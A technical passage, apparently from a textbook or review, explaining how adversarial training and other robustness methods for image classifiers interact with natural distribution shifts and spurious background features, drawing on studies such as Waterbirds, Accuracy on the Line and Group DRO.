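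Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video datasets in which neighbouring frames look almost identical to a human viewer. Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst frame among neighbouring ones, which makes this natural shift the one most like a small perturbation. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy overall. On the worst frames, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

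The advantage mostly disappeared on newly collected photographs. Across networks with special training, robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set. On a set of artistic renditions, however, an adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped more consistently, but only slightly, at best reducing the loss of accuracy on the new test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

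Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers, and to data that included satellite and wildlife images. They rescaled each accuracy with the inverse normal distribution function Φ⁻¹. On many shifts, a line relating rescaled accuracy on P to rescaled accuracy on the shifted data then explained over 99% of the variation. More training data from P, longer training and different network designs moved classifiers along the line without changing it.

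The two Gaussian clusters offer an explanation. Suppose that under Q the centres ±θ become ±(αθ + βu), where u is a random direction of length 1, and the noise grows from σ to γσ. For a linear classifier with weights w, scaled to length 1, the rescaled accuracies are

under P: w·θ/σ, under Q: (α/γ)(w·θ/σ) + (β/(γσ))(w·u).

In high dimensions, a random u is almost perpendicular to any w chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. All such classifiers then lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, 95% accuracy under P becomes 87.5% under Q, and 99% becomes 94.8%.

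The argument fails if someone chooses u after seeing the classifier, though the robust-error guarantee still holds. With u = −w and β/(γσ) = 1, the accuracy falls from 95% to 56%. A second classifier, equally accurate under P but with weights nearly perpendicular to w, would still have about 87%. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can be far from linear in such cases.

Noise can weaken the linear relation between accuracy on original and shifted images even without an adversary. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, a line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93%. On the hospital dataset Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one.

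### When better scores mean worse results elsewhere

On some datasets the relation reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, kept most of a network trained on Camelyon17 fixed and retrained its last layer many times, with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. Versions of the same network that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were often less accurate on the new one. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

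An earlier study had missed this reversal on similar data. When Teney and colleagues kept only versions trained for the same length and plotted all networks together, the reversal disappeared from their results too. Choosing networks by their accuracy on P also hides it, because this discards the networks that do better under Q.

More training data doesn't necessarily improve accuracy under Q. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines training sets with wrong labels and many irrelevant features. In its linear experiments, a larger sample always raised accuracy under P, but it lowered accuracy under Q when the training set had wrong labels. No PAC bound on the error under P rules out this drop.

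### Large pretrained models

Most of these results date from 2020 to 2024 and concern networks trained on one dataset of labelled images. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) finds that the line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on four shifted versions of it is different for models trained on images and text than for image-only networks. ImageNet accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict which model does better on the shifted images.

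Adversarial training doesn't seem to give these models general robustness either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on classifying images, marking objects in them and answering questions about them. The adversarially trained version did worse than the original in most cases under natural variation. Some forms of adversarial training still do better than others. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one network, which was consistently more accurate on unseen corruptions of CIFAR images than the other adversarially trained networks in the comparison.

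*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, a language-model experiment from July 2026, gives an extreme example of a reversal. Its model can follow either of two policies, and its two test distributions contain the same questions. Rewarding correct answers on one distribution raised accuracy there and reduced it to 0% on the other. The model could still answer the questions, but it had learned to follow the wrong policy on the second distribution. The researchers built the model to show this effect, so the result shows that such a collapse is possible but not how common it is.

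### Can a stable trend replace a guarantee?

A line fitted to hundreds of networks predicted the best CIFAR-10 network's score on shifted images to within one point, for shifts that the robust-error guarantee doesn't cover. This makes the line more informative than a vacuous bound, and reasonable to use when choosing between two similar networks for a known kind of shift.

But fitting the line requires data from Q. With 10,000 labelled images from Q, we can measure a trained network's ordinary error on Q to within 1.4 points at 95% confidence, without assuming any trend. The line saves work mainly when there are many networks to compare or when labels are scarce. A line fitted to one shift can't be reused for another, because the slopes differ too much. For ImageNet networks in fog, ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images come with only about one more point on the foggy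 ones.

The line also describes networks as a group, while a guarantee has to hold for the particular network in use. The noise collapse occurred in one of four published networks trained with the same method, and that network's score on the original images did not predict it.

Good results on the benchmark's 19 CIFAR-10 shifts don't support a statistical guarantee about new shifts. Researchers chose the 19 because they were familiar or easy to produce, and several are close variants of each other. Suppose they were instead independent draws from the population of shifts a network will meet, and the network did well on all 19. Even then, we could only say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most 15% of that population.

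## Misleading background features: when adversarial training hurts or helps

Adversarial training helps with some distribution shifts and hurts with others, and benchmark averages don't explain why. One cause of harm is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. Photographs of ducks usually show water, so a classifier can do well by relying mostly on the water instead of the bird, but it then fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn. Researchers call the water a spurious feature and the shape of the bird a core feature.

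### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each as a waterbird or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird are on water and half are on land.

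Sagawa and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images with four combinations of bird and background. It classified 97.3% of the test images correctly when the researchers weighted the combinations as in the training set, but only 60.0% for the worst combination, even though it had fitted all its training images perfectly.

Like the growing share of older patients, this shift changes the proportions of the groups but not the individual inputs, so a guarantee of robustness to small pixel changes doesn't cover it. The density-ratio bound does apply, but because the rare backgrounds become ten times as common, it guarantees only that an error of 2.7% will rise to at most 27%.

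Adversarial training could still help in practice if it made networks rely less on backgrounds, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it often makes them rely on backgrounds more. Several earlier papers had given some reason to expect less reliance, since they blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious features.

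### How an attacker makes the background attractive

Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from Gaussian features. Y depends only on the core features, plus noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. The model predicts θ·X, where θ is its list of weights, and the adversary can change X by an amount of size at most ε. The worst change adds exactly ε‖θ‖ to the absolute error, where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. Which measure applies depends on how the attack is limited:

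- If the limit is on the total change, added up over all features, ‖θ‖ is the largest single weight.
- If it is on the Euclidean length of the change, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ.
- If it is on the change to each feature separately, as with 8/255 per pixel, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Averaged over the data, the squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π)σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error. Adversarial training therefore trades ordinary error against the size of the weights, and using a spurious feature can make the weights smaller.

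For example, suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature that copies it almost exactly. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or split the weight equally between the two, with nearly the same ordinary error. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone also works. These are the values of ‖θ‖:

| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Split equally | Spurious feature only, values three times as large |
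|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Each feature separately | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under the first two limits, splitting the weight between the two features forces the attacker to divide its budget. A separate limit for each feature lets the attacker change both fully, so splitting the weight doesn't help. The spurious feature becomes worth using only if its values are larger, because a change of size ε then has less effect.

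Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. Under the first two limits, reliance on the spurious features rose with the attacker's budget. Under the third, it rose only after they scaled those features up. When they then broke the correlation, the model that used every feature was consistently more vulnerable than one restricted to the core features.

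The analysis assumes unlimited data and a clean separation between core and spurious features. Backgrounds fit the second assumption fairly well, but a feature such as an object's colour does not.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with two ordinary networks of the same designs. Ten of the 20 were trained against image changes of limited Euclidean length, and the other ten against changes limited at each pixel.

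For Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network and compared accuracy on common and rare combinations of bird and background. All ten networks trained with a Euclidean limit had a larger accuracy gap between the two than the ordinary network did, as did six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit.

They also used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy each network lost when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten Euclidean networks lost more than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten per-pixel networks did. One network trained with the largest Euclidean budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

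That network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, at 56.1% against 75.8% for its counterpart, which complicates the comparison. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on the original ones. This ratio was about the same for all networks under noise, blur and similar corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact. On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Backgrounds may explain only part of this difference, because ObjectNet also changes viewpoints.

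The evidence is strong for Euclidean limits but weak for per-pixel limits, where five or six networks out of ten showed the effect, about as many as expected by chance. In some larger networks, per-pixel training even seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the linear theory doesn't explain.

Another experiment shows why a spurious feature can help a classifier withstand attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class, then trained ordinary networks on them. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is too much for a small perturbation to undo.

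### When a per-pixel limit helps

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows when a limit on each feature reduces reliance on a spurious feature. It builds on the theory of ordinary training in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024).

The label y is +1 or −1. The simplest version has two features, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The core feature is centred at yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred at yμ₂ with probability ζ and at −yμ₂ otherwise, so ζ is the strength of the false correlation. Each feature's separability, μ₁² or μ₂², is larger when the feature makes the classes easier to tell apart.

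Because real adversarial training is hard to analyse, Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure:

1. Find the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the clean training distribution.
2. Move every training example by ε in each feature, in the direction that most lowers this classifier's score for the correct label.
3. Find the best linear classifier for the moved data, and test it on clean data where the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

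Solving their model for ε = 0.5 gives the following results. "Relative weight" is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature.

| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Relative weight, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.35, 0.22 | 96.4%, 97.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 0.89, 2.87 | 63.0%, 52.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.17, 0.15 | 82.4%, 82.8% |

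The perturbation helps in the first row but hurts in the second, where accuracy falls from 28% to 6% when the spurious feature disagrees with the label.

The average signals explain most of this. The perturbation subtracts 0.5 from each feature's average signal, so the weaker signal loses a larger share. The core signal averages μ₁, and the spurious signal averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂ because it points the wrong way in a fraction 1 − ζ of examples. In the first row, the spurious signal falls from 0.9 to 0.4, losing more than half, while the core signal falls only from 2 to 1.5. In the second row, the core signal loses half and the spurious signal 28%. The third row has the same separabilities as the second, but its weaker correlation reduces the average spurious signal to 0.8, which the perturbation lowers to 0.3.

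Wang and colleagues find the same pattern with a much smaller perturbation of ε = 0.01. When the correlation is strong, the per-feature limit helps if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, but can hurt if the spurious feature is easier to separate. When the correlation is moderate, the limit helps over a wide range of separabilities.

Under a Euclidean limit, the attack instead concentrates on the feature with the largest weight, which in the first row is the core feature. With a perturbation of the same total length, the relative weight rises from 0.35 to 0.41 and accuracy drops to 95.8%. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that Euclidean limits are the more harmful kind.

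All of Wang and colleagues' experiments use synthetic data with two features. Training with a new attack at every step gave similar results to the two-stage procedure, which supports the simplification for linear classifiers. They have not tested the prediction on images, where separability is hard to measure. Differences in separability could explain why Moayeri and colleagues' per-pixel results were mixed, but this is a guess.

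### Easy to flip or misleading

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small change within the perturbation budget can flip, whether or not those features determine the label. This helps if the feature is a faint watermark that happens to match the label, but it also discourages the network from using fine details of a beak that do identify the bird. A lake that fills half the picture is hard to flip, so the network can keep relying on it.

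None of this depends on how often birds and backgrounds will match in the test data, so information about that has to come from somewhere else, such as group labels. Sagawa and colleagues used them to minimize the training loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, a method called Group DRO. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image, raised it to 84.6%. With the same penalty, ordinary training reached only 21.3%, because it traded accuracy on the rare groups for accuracy on the common ones.

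*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) presents a method that can guard against both kinds of shift. It allows any change in group proportions and, within each group, any movement up to a fixed infinity-Wasserstein distance. It measures this distance in the network's internal representation, not in pixels, and allows more movement in smaller groups. In one test, the task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. When the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set did, worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for the new method. Without this extra shift, the two methods were about equal, at 89.3% and 90.4%.

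Group labels are useful only if the training data contain some exceptions, because otherwise no amount of data can separate the bird from the background. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for data from several sources, such as different hospitals. If γ, a measure of how much the spurious features differ between sources, is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the core features. For one type of shift, halving γ roughly quadruples the required sample size, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones.

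### When a training penalty covers a shift

*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) studies more generally when a training penalty protects against a later shift. Each input moves by a random amount Δ that is independent of the input and leaves the label unchanged, as with sensor noise. This setting excludes misleading features like those in Waterbirds. The matrix Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] describes the directions in which inputs will move. Training adds a penalty of strength λ on the model's sensitivity in the directions given by a second matrix, Σ′.

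The main theorem concerns a linear model. If v is the list of weights without a penalty, the penalized weights are

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v,

and wᵀΣw measures how much the shift still moves the model's output. As λ grows, this quantity goes to zero for every possible v exactly when Σ′ penalizes every direction in which inputs can move. If Σ′ misses one of those directions, some v keeps a sensitivity that no larger λ can remove.

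Suppose v = (1, 1), the first feature carries the label, and the shift moves only the second, with variance 1. For λ = 5:

| Penalty on | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Remaining sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Both equally | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Feature 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |

Rajput recommends penalizing all directions equally when nobody knows how inputs will move, because this covers every possible direction. In the linear model, though, this does little for classification, because the equal penalty multiplies all weights by the same factor. A classifier that uses the sign of w·x therefore gives every input the same label as before. The measured sensitivity falls only because all the scores shrink.

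The model also can't represent the problem that Moayeri and colleagues studied. Its training objective treats each direction separately, so penalizing a core feature can't make the classifier rely more on a spurious one. When features are correlated, a penalty that covers every direction, as the Euclidean limit does, can increase reliance on the background.

The theorem describes the limit as λ grows without bound, and Rajput's experiments show that practical penalties can behave differently. In one test on clothing images, the shift moved inputs along known directions. Deleting those directions from the input raised accuracy under the shift from 39.9% to 75.8%, while deleting the wrong ones raised it to 44.1%. When Rajput trained with a penalty instead, the correct directions gave 64.6% and the wrong ones 61.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

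On CIFAR-10, Rajput also tried a penalty based on the average directions of PGD attacks. Training with this penalty gave 73.8% accuracy on images with random noise, compared with 62.2% for adversarial training, but only 16.6% under PGD attacks, where adversarial training reached 44.6%.
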